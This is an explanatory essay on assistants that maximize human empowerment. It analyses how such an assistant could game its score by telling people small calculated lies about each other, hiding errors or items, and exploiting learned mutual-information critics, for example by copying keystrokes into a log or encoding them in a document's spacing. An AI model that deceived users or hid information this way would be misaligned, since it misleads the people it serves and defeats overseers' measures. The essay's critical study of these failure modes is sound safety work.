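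Suppose a person has a panel of eight switches for eight lamps in other rooms, and a screen that shows which lamp is on. They can press one switch or leave all the lamps off, so there are nine possible outcomes. The panel comes in three versions. On the unlabelled panel, each switch works a different lamp, but the person doesn't know which. The labelled panel adds correct labels. The fake panel also has labels, but its switches do nothing, and the screen shows the chosen lamp coming on anyway.

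With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the panels have these values in bits:

| Measure | Unlabelled | Labelled | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity, counting the lamps | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0 |
| Channel capacity, counting what the screen shows | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Goal-attainment power | 0.17 | 3.17 | 0 |
| Goal-attainment power as the person would estimate it | 0.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Channel capacity is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 whenever the nine choices have nine distinct results. Someone at the unlabelled panel can always keep the lamps off, but has only a one in eight chance of lighting the lamp they want, so their goal-attainment power is log₂(1 + 8 × (1/8)²) ≈ 0.17. At the fake panel, they can only keep the lamps off, so their goal-attainment power is log₂ 1 = 0.

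An assistant that maximizes channel capacity would add a ninth unlabelled switch and lamp rather than label the first eight, because the addition would raise capacity to 3.32 bits. It would also lower goal-attainment power from 0.17 to 0.15 bits, because the person would guess correctly less often. Labelling the original eight switches would raise goal-attainment power by 3 bits.

Labels help much less if the person can experiment. Suppose the person can try one switch after another, the screen is accurate, wrong presses do no harm, and each press takes one step with γₕ = 0.99. Goal-attainment power is then about 3.06 bits without labels and 3.14 with them. An assistant that uses this measure therefore has the strongest reason to teach people when they get only one attempt or when mistakes are harmful.

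The last row of the table shows why the assistant must keep a person's expectations separate from their results. In their 2025 model, Heitzig and Potham calculate two chances of success for each goal. One is the person's own estimate, which helps determine what the person does. The other is the assistant's estimate of how often the person would succeed. Only the assistant's estimate counts towards the person's power. At the fake panel, the person's estimate for each lamp is 100% and the assistant's is zero. If a designer used the person's estimate in the score, or asked people how much control they had, the fake panel would score as well as the labelled one.

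### Falsehoods that raise the score

When one person uses one panel, goal-attainment power is higher if the labels are correct, because someone who trusts wrong labels can't light the lamp they want. But the score depends on what people achieve, so a false belief can sometimes raise it by helping them achieve more.

Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant might mislead people about each other's behaviour if accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. This could happen when the best result for the group is far from any equilibrium (a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour). They haven't analysed the prediction formally, but a small example shows how it could work.

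Suppose two people have labelled panels that share a power supply, and each wants to light a lamp. Each can tap a switch or hold it down to draw more power. If both tap, each lamp comes on 80% of the time. If one holds and the other taps, the holder's lamp always comes on and the other person's comes on 40% of the time. If both hold, the supply fails and neither lamp comes on. Each person should therefore do the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

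The possible results are below, where P is the two people's combined power with ξ = 1. For simplicity, P excludes the goal of keeping the lamps off.

| What they believe | What they do | Chances of success | P (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | One always holds, the other taps | 100% and 40% | 0.14 |
| The truth | Each holds a third of the time | 67% and 67% | 0.83 |
| Each believes the other will hold | Both tap | 80% and 80% | 1.36 |

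The first two rows are the only equilibria. If their beliefs are accurate, the two people can't both keep tapping, because either would gain by holding. The assistant gets the highest score by telling each person that the other will hold. Both statements are false, and both people do better than they would if each held a third of the time.

The assistant could get the same result honestly by disabling the hold function or enforcing an agreement to tap, so it gains from lying only if these options are unavailable or take more effort. The lie also stops working once the two compare what it told them. They might then distrust the labels too, but the assistant accounts for this loss of trust only if its world model predicts it.

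Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's combined power by their measure. This is a weak defence because the measure counts how often people reach their goals and gives no separate weight to whether they understand their situation. In the example, both people light their lamps more often but can no longer make an informed decision about sharing the power supply.

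A designer could remove the incentive to lie by having the assistant's model treat people's beliefs as fixed. This would also remove the incentive to teach, because both incentives come from the assumption that what the assistant tells people can change what they achieve.

### A penalty for false expectations

Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty to the assistant's reward based on the "Shannon divergence" between what people expect others to do and what the assistant's model predicts they will do. They proposed it in a 2025 paper to discourage lying about other people's behaviour, and added in a 2026 paper that it would encourage the assistant to share its model with people. Both papers describe the penalty in a single sentence, and they haven't tested it or said how heavily it should count.

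They also don't give a formula. One measure that fits the name is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. In the power-supply example, each person is certain that the other will hold, but the other always taps, so the divergence is 1 bit per person. With η = 1, the lie raises the assistant's reward by about 0.17 over the equilibrium in which each holds a third of the time. A penalty of more than about 0.09 per bit would therefore outweigh this gain.

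But the assistant could tell a smaller lie. A perfectly rational person will tap if they think the other is more than one-third likely to hold. If the assistant persuades each of them that the chance is 34%, both still tap, but the divergence is only about 0.2 bits each. The penalty would have to be about 0.44 per bit to prevent this. Like the similarity factor for changed values, the penalty makes manipulation less rewarding but doesn't forbid it, so the assistant can look for the effective falsehood with the smallest penalty.

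The penalty also applies only to beliefs about other people's behaviour. The assistant could falsely tell both people that holding a switch damages the panel, so that they tap it instead. Each would correctly expect the other to tap, so the divergence would be zero. Useful falsehoods about a person's health, abilities or deadlines would also go unpenalized.

Some predictions about people come true because people believe them. If the assistant tells one person that the other will hold, and tells the other that the first will tap, both have reason to do what it predicted. Because the predictions match what happens, the penalty for divergence doesn't discourage the assistant from deciding who gets the reliable supply, although its aversion to inequality does discourage this particular arrangement.

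The penalty also compares people's expectations with the assistant's model of their behaviour, and that model may be wrong. If two colleagues trust each other and the assistant underestimates how cooperative they are, it can reduce the penalty by persuading them to expect less of each other.

### When hiding information helps

An assistant may have reasons to withhold information even if its goals exactly match the person's. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this in assistance games where the human and the assistant may each observe things the other can't.

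They call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who has it could reproduce the other by discarding or scrambling information, without knowing the true state, but not the other way round.

In one example, a person asks for a list of available versions of a piece of software. Only some are compatible with the rest of the system, and only the assistant knows which. If the assistant can't send a message, the best it can do is hide the incompatible versions so that the person picks one that works. The shorter list contains less information if the assistant might have removed entries at random. But a person who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shorter list, unlike the full one, which versions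 are compatible.

Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. They prove that at least one optimal pair of human and assistant policies involves no such interference. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to hide individual items if it knows nothing the human doesn't, or if it can send unlimited messages. But they expect hiding to remain relevant in practice because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

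Hiding items also has a drawback if the person knows something the assistant doesn't. Emmons and colleagues study a model in which a product's value is the sum of two features, one visible to the person and the other sometimes visible to the assistant. When the assistant hides a product that looks bad to it, the person can't see the feature that might have made the product a good choice. The more private information the assistant has, the more it gains by hiding products.

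An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees in order to find out what they want. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing, and the assistant later has to choose for them between one of these and one built for graphics. If the person picks their favourite of the first two, the assistant learns nothing about the choice it will have to make. It learns more by making one of the computers look like a graphics machine. This is troubling because the assistant does best by showing the person something false, even though it shares their interests. The incentive disappears if the person and the assistant can tell each other what they know.

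The last reason is human error. In the example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better, so its reader expects the better setting to be worth 4. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the results are:

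| What the person reads | Error rate when the better setting is worth 1 | Error rate when it is worth 7 | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 26.9% | 0.1% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary does slightly better because the person chooses more carefully when they don't know that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues say this is because a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include the manual's length. The benefit comes entirely from assuming that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If real users chose the better setting whenever they knew which it was, the summary would have no advantage. The example is therefore weak evidence that assistants should simplify information, but it shows that an assistant with a particular model of human error can have a reason to withhold facts.

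In these games, a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Interference leaves them less certain but not systematically wrong, so Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it deception. By contrast, the fake panel works only on a user who doesn't know that its screen always reports success, and the lie about the power supply works only on people who don't know that the assistant always tells it.

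### Scores based on how people feel

The assistant's payoff in these games depends on the actual result, which can also give it a reason to reveal bad news. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install software that a person needs for an experiment, and the installation succeeds half the time. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed, while not running it is worth 0. Without an error report, the person should never run the experiment, because the average payoff would be −0.5. With a report, they run it only when the installation succeeded and get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on error reporting.

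An assistant trained on people's ratings may hide its errors, because a visible error can lower its rating. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training can reward a system for hiding error messages. The screen on the fake panel also hides errors.

People can also feel in control without any false report. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. In experiments by Ellen Langer in the 1970s, people who chose their own lottery ticket wanted much more money to give it up than people who were handed one, although choosing didn't improve the odds. A higher asking price doesn't prove that someone expects to win, and when later experimenters asked people directly about their chances, choosing rarely raised their estimates. So it is unclear how much an assistant could increase someone's sense of control by offering meaningless choices. A false report of success is more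 dependable, because it gives the person evidence that their choice worked.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that it was distorting people's understanding or replacing their judgement. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition doesn't count the options a person has, so a prisoner can be less disempowered than a millionaire.

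Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes, which they called disempowerment potential. A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. It also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

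Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, an assistant might confirm someone's delusion that the government was plotting against them. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

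Most of the distorted beliefs didn't start with the assistant. In the most common pattern, users looked for confirmation, the assistant gave it emphatically, and the users built on it. The assistant distorted actions mainly by writing complete messages, often to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. These messages wouldn't lower a user's channel capacity, since the user could still have written something else.

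Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm from distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and from distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it, saying it didn't sound like them. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because many people never return to report what happened and others never realize they were misled.

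They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of positive ratings than average. When there were signs that harm had already occurred, the result depended on its type:

| Signs of actual harm | Share of positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | above average |
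| Distorted value judgements | well below average |
| Distorted actions | well below average |

Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs used to identify the last two often included regret, so low ratings are unsurprising. People who had adopted a false belief usually still held it, so, like someone at the fake panel, they had no reason to complain and were pleased with the conversation.

These findings support the worry about rating-based scores, but they don't show that users prefer to be misled. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

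The classifiers also have limits. More than 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreement. That figure is also weak evidence of accuracy in rare cases. If the classifiers wrongly marked just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. But the initial filter missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and its models did the rating, so a replication by an outside group on another company's assistant would be valuable.

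Even better classifiers couldn't establish what a person would have believed or done without the assistant. Someone with a delusion might have found confirmation elsewhere, and someone who sent a message the assistant wrote might have written a worse one alone. The classifiers also processed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over months, and they couldn't check most claims about the user's life. To measure a loss of control, researchers would have to compare what people who used the assistant later managed to do with what similar people managed without it.

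Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use to train assistants. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the best answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. Selecting from larger sets didn't reduce the share of disempowering answers, or increase it much. The preference model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained an assistant directly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

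## Exploiting learned estimates of empowerment

An assistant that maximizes empowerment usually needs a learned estimate of how much control a person has, because nobody can compute this exactly outside small environments. The estimate stands in for the person's actual control, much as a preference model stands in for people's judgements. The assistant can raise the estimate by giving the person more control, but it can also look for situations in which the estimate is too high.

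Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every later state after every sequence of actions. The lunar lander that Du and colleagues used accepts six commands, so there are about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of 20 commands. In Overcooked, each state is an image, and there are too many possible images to list. Developers therefore train networks to estimate empowerment, using samples of what people did and what happened next.

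### Guessing the action from its result

One way to estimate mutual information is to train a network, q, to guess the action from the result. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive the formula, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003:

I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a|s′)]

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the result, and q(a|s′) is the probability the network assigns to the action the person took. If a person presses buttons at random on the panel with four buttons and four lamps, H(A) is 2 bits. A network that always assigns the right button a probability of 100% produces an estimate of 2 bits, which is correct. If it assigns 70%, the estimate is 2 + log₂ 0.7 ≈ 1.49 bits. A network that has learned nothing assigns 25% to each button, so its estimate is 2 + log₂ 0.25 = 0 bits.

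The estimate can't exceed the true mutual information, which is H(A) + E[log₂ p(a|s′)], where p is the correct probability. The estimate uses the network's probability q instead of p, so it falls short by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative. This gives some protection against gaming, because an estimate of 1.9 bits means that the person's actions carry at least 1.9 bits of information about the result, however bad the network is.

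The protection depends on knowing H(A). This is easy for channel capacity, because the calculation sets how often each action is tried. But effective empowerment depends on the person's own habits, which the assistant has to model. Suppose someone always presses the first of two buttons, so the true mutual information is zero. If the assistant's model gives that button a 50% chance, it puts H(A) at 1 bit. If a network sees the first lamp and always correctly guesses which button was pressed, nothing is subtracted from H(A), and the estimate is 1 bit too high.

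In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) propose estimating mutual information by subtracting one estimated entropy from another. They recommend this method because it can give realistic values when mutual information is large, but they acknowledge that the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

### Scoring real and shuffled pairs

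Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, avoid having to know H(A). Their estimator, MINE, trains a network called a critic to give a score, T, to each pair of an action and a result. It compares real pairs with shuffled ones, in which the action comes from one moment and the result from another:

I(A;S′) ≥ E[T on real pairs] − ln E[eᵀ on shuffled pairs]

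The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The critic's objective rises when it scores real pairs highly, but the second term cancels the increase if the critic scores every pair highly.

This inequality holds for exact averages. MINE has to use sample averages, whose logarithms tend to be too low, and this makes the estimate too high. Poole and colleagues therefore conclude that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

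Contrastive estimators, the kind that ESR uses, train a critic to identify which of K candidate actions was actually taken, given one result. A perfect critic assigns the real action a probability of 1, compared with 1/K by chance, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits.

The estimate starts to fall short well before the ceiling. Suppose every action has its own outcome, all actions are equally likely, and the critic is perfect. Some of the 255 false candidates will still match the result by coincidence, and the critic can't tell them from the real one. The average estimates, in bits, are:

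| True mutual information | Contrastive estimate, 256 candidates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 3.96 |
| 8 | 7.17 |
| 12 | 7.94 |
| 16 | 8.00 |

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that the estimate stays below the true value however many candidates there are. Their figures are slightly too low. For a true value of 2 bits, they say the estimate can't exceed 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 with 64, but a perfect critic on the four-button panel averages 1.32 and 1.97. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that if the true value is above the ceiling, the estimate will settle near the ceiling after a few rounds of training.

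The ceiling matters more when the estimate covers more actions. One command to the lander can carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, so a ceiling of 8 bits does not limit the estimate. A sequence of 20 commands can carry almost 52 bits. An assistant that raised a person's empowerment over such a sequence from 12 bits to 16 would gain only 0.06 bits of reward, so it would have almost no incentive to do so. Poole and colleagues offer a compromise that raises the ceiling to log₂(K/α), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 0.01 the ceiling is about 14.6 bits, but the estimates are noisier.

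A low ceiling would make an assistant do too little rather than cause harm. However, ESR's reward is the difference between its two critics' scores, not the capped quantity, and neither score has a ceiling. The difference also isn't a lower bound, because it is too high whenever the critic that isn't given the human's action produces too low a score. An assistant could gain reward by moving to states whose likelihood this critic underestimates.

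Ryu and colleagues describe another weakness of contrastive critics. A test in which only the actions vary determines the critic's probability ratio only up to a factor that can vary between results. An assistant could collect reward by seeking out results for which this factor is large. ESR runs the test in both directions, which leaves a single constant for all results if training is perfect. Even that constant matters if the assistant can affect the length of an episode, because a positive constant adds reward at every extra step.

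### How much a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method promises that, whatever the data are like, its answer will be a true lower bound at least 99% of the time. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, that method will almost always (with a probability of at least 96%) report no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

With 1,000 samples the limit is about 27 bits, and with a million it is about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples. The limit restricts estimates for long sequences of actions but not for single keystrokes. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the general consequence, which is that the required sample size grows exponentially with mutual information.

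The limit exists because samples miss rare events. N samples will miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time. The second term in MINE's formula averages eᵀ, so a single rare pair with a high score can dominate the average.

This also explains why a lower bound offers no protection when the critic overfits. Suppose the results are images, no two pairs are alike, and the person's actions have no effect on the images. A critic that memorizes 1,000 real pairs can score each of them 20 and every shuffled pair 0. The formula then gives 20 nats of mutual information, although the true value is zero. If one in 1,000 of the possible shuffled pairs also scored 20 but none of these had been sampled, the correct second term would be about 13 nats, and the formula should have given only about 7. McAllester and Stratos therefore argue that a reliable bound must stay below ln 1,000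 ≈ 6.9.

Belghazi and colleagues published a theorem stating that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) cites error limits for bounded, sufficiently regular data and concludes that MINE is unlikely to overestimate mutual information when the sample is large. This is compatible with McAllester and Stratos's result, which rules out only a guarantee that covers all data. But the 2022 paper's conclusion assumes that nobody chose the data with the critic in mind, and an assistant chooses which situations the person ends up in.

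The estimates are also noisy. In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, Song and Ermon (2019) prove that even with a perfect critic, an estimator closely related to MINE has a variance of at least (eᴵ − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of samples. The same lower bound holds for MINE in the limit of large n. With 256 samples, the standard deviation is at least 1.4 bits when the true value is 8 bits, and at least 5.8 bits when it is 12 bits.

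Song and Ermon also checked whether estimators obey basic rules of mutual information. In one test they measured how much the top rows of an image reveal about the whole, then repeated this with two unrelated images at once. The estimate should have doubled, but with critic-based estimators it barely rose when the top rows made up a large part of the image. An assistant that relied on such an estimator might assign no value to giving a person control of a second, unrelated device. No estimator passed every test, and Song and Ermon concluded that optimizing these estimates may have little to do with optimizing mutual information.

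Clipping extreme scores in the second term reduced the variance, by nearly two orders of magnitude in some tests. But clipping is a poor defence against an optimizer because it also limits the deduction for a critic that scores shuffled pairs too highly, so the estimate can exceed the true value.

### Wind that looks like control

The simplest way to exploit an estimate of empowerment is to increase something it counts as control but that isn't. AvE rewards the variance of the person's final position. Suppose a person can move one step left or right, to −1 or +1, so the variance is 1. If the assistant switches on a fan that blows them three steps left or right at random, the variance rises to 1 + 9 = 10, because the fan is independent of the person's move and the variances add.

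The person's final position is now −4, −2, 2 or 4. Whichever of these they aim for, they reach it only half the time, so with ζ = 2 their goal-attainment power falls from 1 bit to 0. Mutual information stays at 1 bit, because each position is possible after only one of the two moves, so an observer who sees the exact position can still work out what the person did. If the person can sense only whether they are to the left or right of where they started, mutual information falls to zero. If the wind follows a bell curve with the same variance, it falls to about 0.08 bits.

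AvE's measure assumes that noise is weak and even, and the fan violates that assumption. A better estimator would fix the problem by simulating each move many times, measuring the variance among the repeats, and subtracting it. That would leave 10 − 9 = 1, as before, but it would require many more simulations.

### Critics that are wrong in the assistant's favour

A learned critic can estimate empowerment as too high or too low, but an assistant that picks the action with the highest estimate favors overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 actions that are equally good for the person, and the critic's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bit. On average, the critic will overestimate the chosen action by 2.5 bits. The average overestimate is 1.5 bits with ten actions and 3.9 bits with 10,000. A more capable assistant can compare more actions, so the same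 critic will overestimate its choices by more.

The errors may be much larger in unfamiliar states. For example, the critic might give every pair, real or shuffled, a score of 10 in a room that never appeared in the training data. An up-to-date second term would cancel this score and leave an estimate of zero. But if the program still uses a second term from the old data, which was close to zero, the assistant receives about 10 nats for taking the person to a room where they may control nothing.

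The Barber–Agakov estimate is more robust here. If H(A) is correct and the average is taken over what actually happened in the new room, the network's errors can only lower the estimate. This protection disappears if the assistant plans with a learned model and is rewarded for outcomes that the model only predicts.

ESR is partly protected because it keeps retraining its critics on the states the assistant visits. Once the assistant has spent time in the new room, the critics should learn that the person's actions make no difference there. A developer who trained the critics once and then froze them would lose this correction. Retraining comes too late if the first visit does lasting harm.

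### A log of every keystroke

Some ways of raising the score involve no error. Suppose a person presses one of 32 equally likely keys, and the key makes a light flash for a single step. ESR measures how much information the key press gives about a state drawn from the future. At γ = 0.9, the draw has only a 10% chance of picking the step with the flash, so the mutual information is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 bits.

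The assistant now starts copying each keystroke into a log file. Every later state contains the log, which shows which key the person pressed, so the mutual information rises to the full 5 bits even though the person can't do anything they couldn't do before.

A perfect estimator would also give 5 bits, because that is the true value. A noisy estimator might give the assistant less reason to keep the log than an accurate one. The problem is the definition of the state. Klyubin and colleagues' original version of empowerment counts only what the person senses, so a hidden file adds nothing, but the assistant could display the file in a corner of the screen. Goal-attainment power doesn't count the log if the designer's list of goals leaves it out. If every state counts as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2026, each possible text of the log is another goal the person can achieve.

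### Failures in trained systems

The wind and keystroke cases are inferences from the formulas. The assistants in the AvE and ESR experiments could not create random disturbances or write files, so the experiments could not have shown either case.

Du and colleagues observed a small failure that they attribute to a bad estimate. In a version of the block-moving task that started with the person trapped in a corner, the assistant that counted end states succeeded in all 100 trials, and the one that used variance succeeded in 99. They explain that variance, the inaccurate measure, occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. The copilot that hovered is less clear evidence of a bad estimate. A steady craft is easier to control, so the copilot may have been pursuing the right quantity but giving it too much weight.

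In Overcooked's cramped kitchen, the human earned far less reward with AvE than with an assistant that moved at random. An uninformative score would have made AvE about as useful as the random assistant, so this result suggests that AvE was pursuing something that got in the human's way. But the published comparison gives only the human's reward, so it doesn't show whether AvE's own score rose as that reward fell.

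*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats ESR's higher rewards as evidence that its critics estimate empowerment well. That inference is weak, because ESR may work for reasons other than the accuracy of its estimates. Ryu and colleagues modified the contrastive method so that it estimated mutual information much more accurately, but this didn't improve its performance at representation learning.

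The paper also warns of reward hacking if the assistant can restrict the information in its own observations. It gives no example, but one is easy to construct. A person who alternates strictly between two buttons scores zero while the assistant can see the last press, because it can predict the next one. If the assistant looks away before a press and looks back afterwards, the press appears unpredictable and the lamp reveals which button it was, so the person scores 1 bit.

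Optimizing a learned estimate can work. Belghazi and colleagues used MINE to increase the mutual information between an image generator's inputs and outputs, and report that this improved the generator. They had to limit the signal from the critic, because mutual information is unbounded and could have overwhelmed the rest of the training.

The clearest evidence that a learned model can overrate the behaviour that exploits it comes from research on recommender systems rather than empowerment. In a simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the learned model of users greatly overrated the manipulative recommender, though not by enough to reverse the ranking.

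Empower, the coding assistant, avoids most of these problems because it uses its estimate only to select training text. An overestimate makes the assistant stop early, which leaves the decision to the programmer. An underestimate is worse, because the assistant then makes a real decision for the programmer that the language model rated as predictable. Ellis and colleagues say that ordinary software may need a more robust estimator than the competition problems they used.

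The same estimate would be a bad reward for reinforcement learning. The programmer's next token is hardest to predict when the program makes no sense, so an assistant trained to maximize the estimate could score well by writing nonsensical code. The estimate is an approximate upper bound on the programmer's empowerment, so it can rise while the true value stays the same.

### Ensembles, held-out critics and restricted features

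Developers can train several critics on different samples and combine them. In the example with 100 equally good actions and errors of 1 bit, the chosen action looks better than it is by these amounts, in bits:

| Score the assistant maximizes | Critics' errors are independent | Critics' errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of five critics | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Lowest of five critics | 0.4 | 2.5 |

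Taking the lowest score gives a pessimistic estimate, which works very well when the critics fail in different places. But critics with the same design and similar data will often fail in the same places, particularly in states that none of them has seen. Results for real ensembles would fall between the two columns, and the assistant would gain most by exploiting the errors that all five critics share.

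A drawback of pessimism is that the assistant would tend to keep people in familiar situations, because the critics' estimates differ most in unfamiliar ones. It might decline to teach someone a new skill because the critics' estimates of how much control the skill would give that person differ widely.

A held-out critic is trained on separate data and plays no part in the assistant's reward. Developers can use it to detect the critic that memorized 1,000 pairs, because that critic's scores are useless on new pairs. If the held-out critic's errors are independent of the first critic's, its estimate for the chosen action is correct on average. This remains true only while developers use the held-out critic sparingly. If they train 100 equally good assistants and release the one it rates highest, the average overestimate is 2.5 bits again. Checking real outcomes is safer than using another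 critic. Developers could ask people to bring about particular results and count how often they succeed, though the developers would have to choose which results to test.

None of this helps with the wind or the log. Five programs measuring the variance would all correctly report 10, and five good critics would all estimate 5 bits for the log.

Restricting the state can help. The assistant would receive credit only for the person's influence on chosen features, such as which doors are open or what a document says. Information about part of the state can't exceed information about all of it, so leaving out the log file removes its 5 bits. Removing features also gives the critic fewer irrelevant details to memorize. Restricting the state doesn't solve the fan problem, though, because almost any list of features would include the person's position.

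An assistant that no longer gets credit for the keystroke log has a reason to put the same information somewhere that still counts. It could encode each keystroke in the document's spacing, where the person would never notice it. If the designer then counted only the document's words, the assistant could encode the keystrokes in its choice of synonyms. Counting fewer features leaves fewer places to hide information, but it also excludes more of what people might want to control. For example, an assistant that counts only words would not help someone with the layout of a poem.

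## General limits on optimization and impact

Penalties for changed values or false beliefs, and ensembles of critics, each address an exploit that someone has already thought of. Designers can also restrict an assistant without identifying the exploit first. They can stop it from always choosing the highest-scoring action, penalize it for changing the world, or give it a minimum to meet instead of a score to maximize.

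Suppose an assistant could rebuild a user's home without asking while the user is at work. The user can reliably reach 1,000 goals now, which is about 10 bits of goal-attainment power. The new house would allow 8,000 goals, or about 13 bits. An assistant that maximizes goal-attainment power would rebuild the house, even though the user would lose 100 of the original goals, such as cooking in the kitchen they grew up in.

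### Soft maximization

Heitzig and Potham have their assistant choose each action a with probability

π(a) ∝ 2^(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that the assistant expects after the action. Each extra bit multiplies an action's probability by 2^β. At β = 0 the assistant acts at random, and as β grows it approaches full maximization. A lower β gives more protection against errors in the score, but the assistant also takes more actions that its own measure rates as disempowering.

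Suppose the assistant makes a single choice between the rebuild and 1,000 ordinary actions that leave the score unchanged. The chance that it rebuilds depends on the gain it expects:

| Expected gain | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 bits | 0.8% | 97% |
| 10 bits | 51% | over 99.9% |

Soft maximization restrains the assistant when the gain from an action is small, but hardly at all when the gain is large. This makes it poorly suited to preventing gaming, because an exploit often scores much higher than any legitimate action.

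A low β doesn't solve this. At β = 1, an assistant that faces the 3-bit choice 100 times has a 55% chance of rebuilding at least once. If it also has 1,000 damaging actions available, each of which takes 3 bits from the user, it picks one of them about 11% of the time. The result also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the rebuild has 1,000 possible floor plans and each counts as a separate action, the chance of a rebuild at β = 1 rises from 0.8% to 89%.

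In their 2025 grid world experiment, Heitzig and Potham raised β from 1 to 5 during training. There was no obvious way to game the score in that grid, so the experiment doesn't test whether soft maximization prevents gaming.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which MIRI described in 2015, start from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful human helper would take. A quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by how often the helper would take it.

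If D(a) is the probability that the helper takes action a, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

Suppose the helper would rebuild a home unasked once in a million choices, doing $200,000 of damage. The expected cost is 20 cents per choice. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% is at most ten times as likely to rebuild the home, so its expected cost is at most $2 per choice. This limit holds even if nobody tells the quantilizer that rebuilding is harmful and rebuilding has an enormous score. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score.

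*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The method needs a trusted distribution in which few actions are harmful, and the paper leaves open where such distributions come from. Records of human helpers contain no examples of things only an advanced AI system could do, so a quantilizer based on them would never do those things, even if they were very useful.

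Lowering q raises the score but weakens the protection. When q is one in a million, the quantilizer in the example always rebuilds the house.

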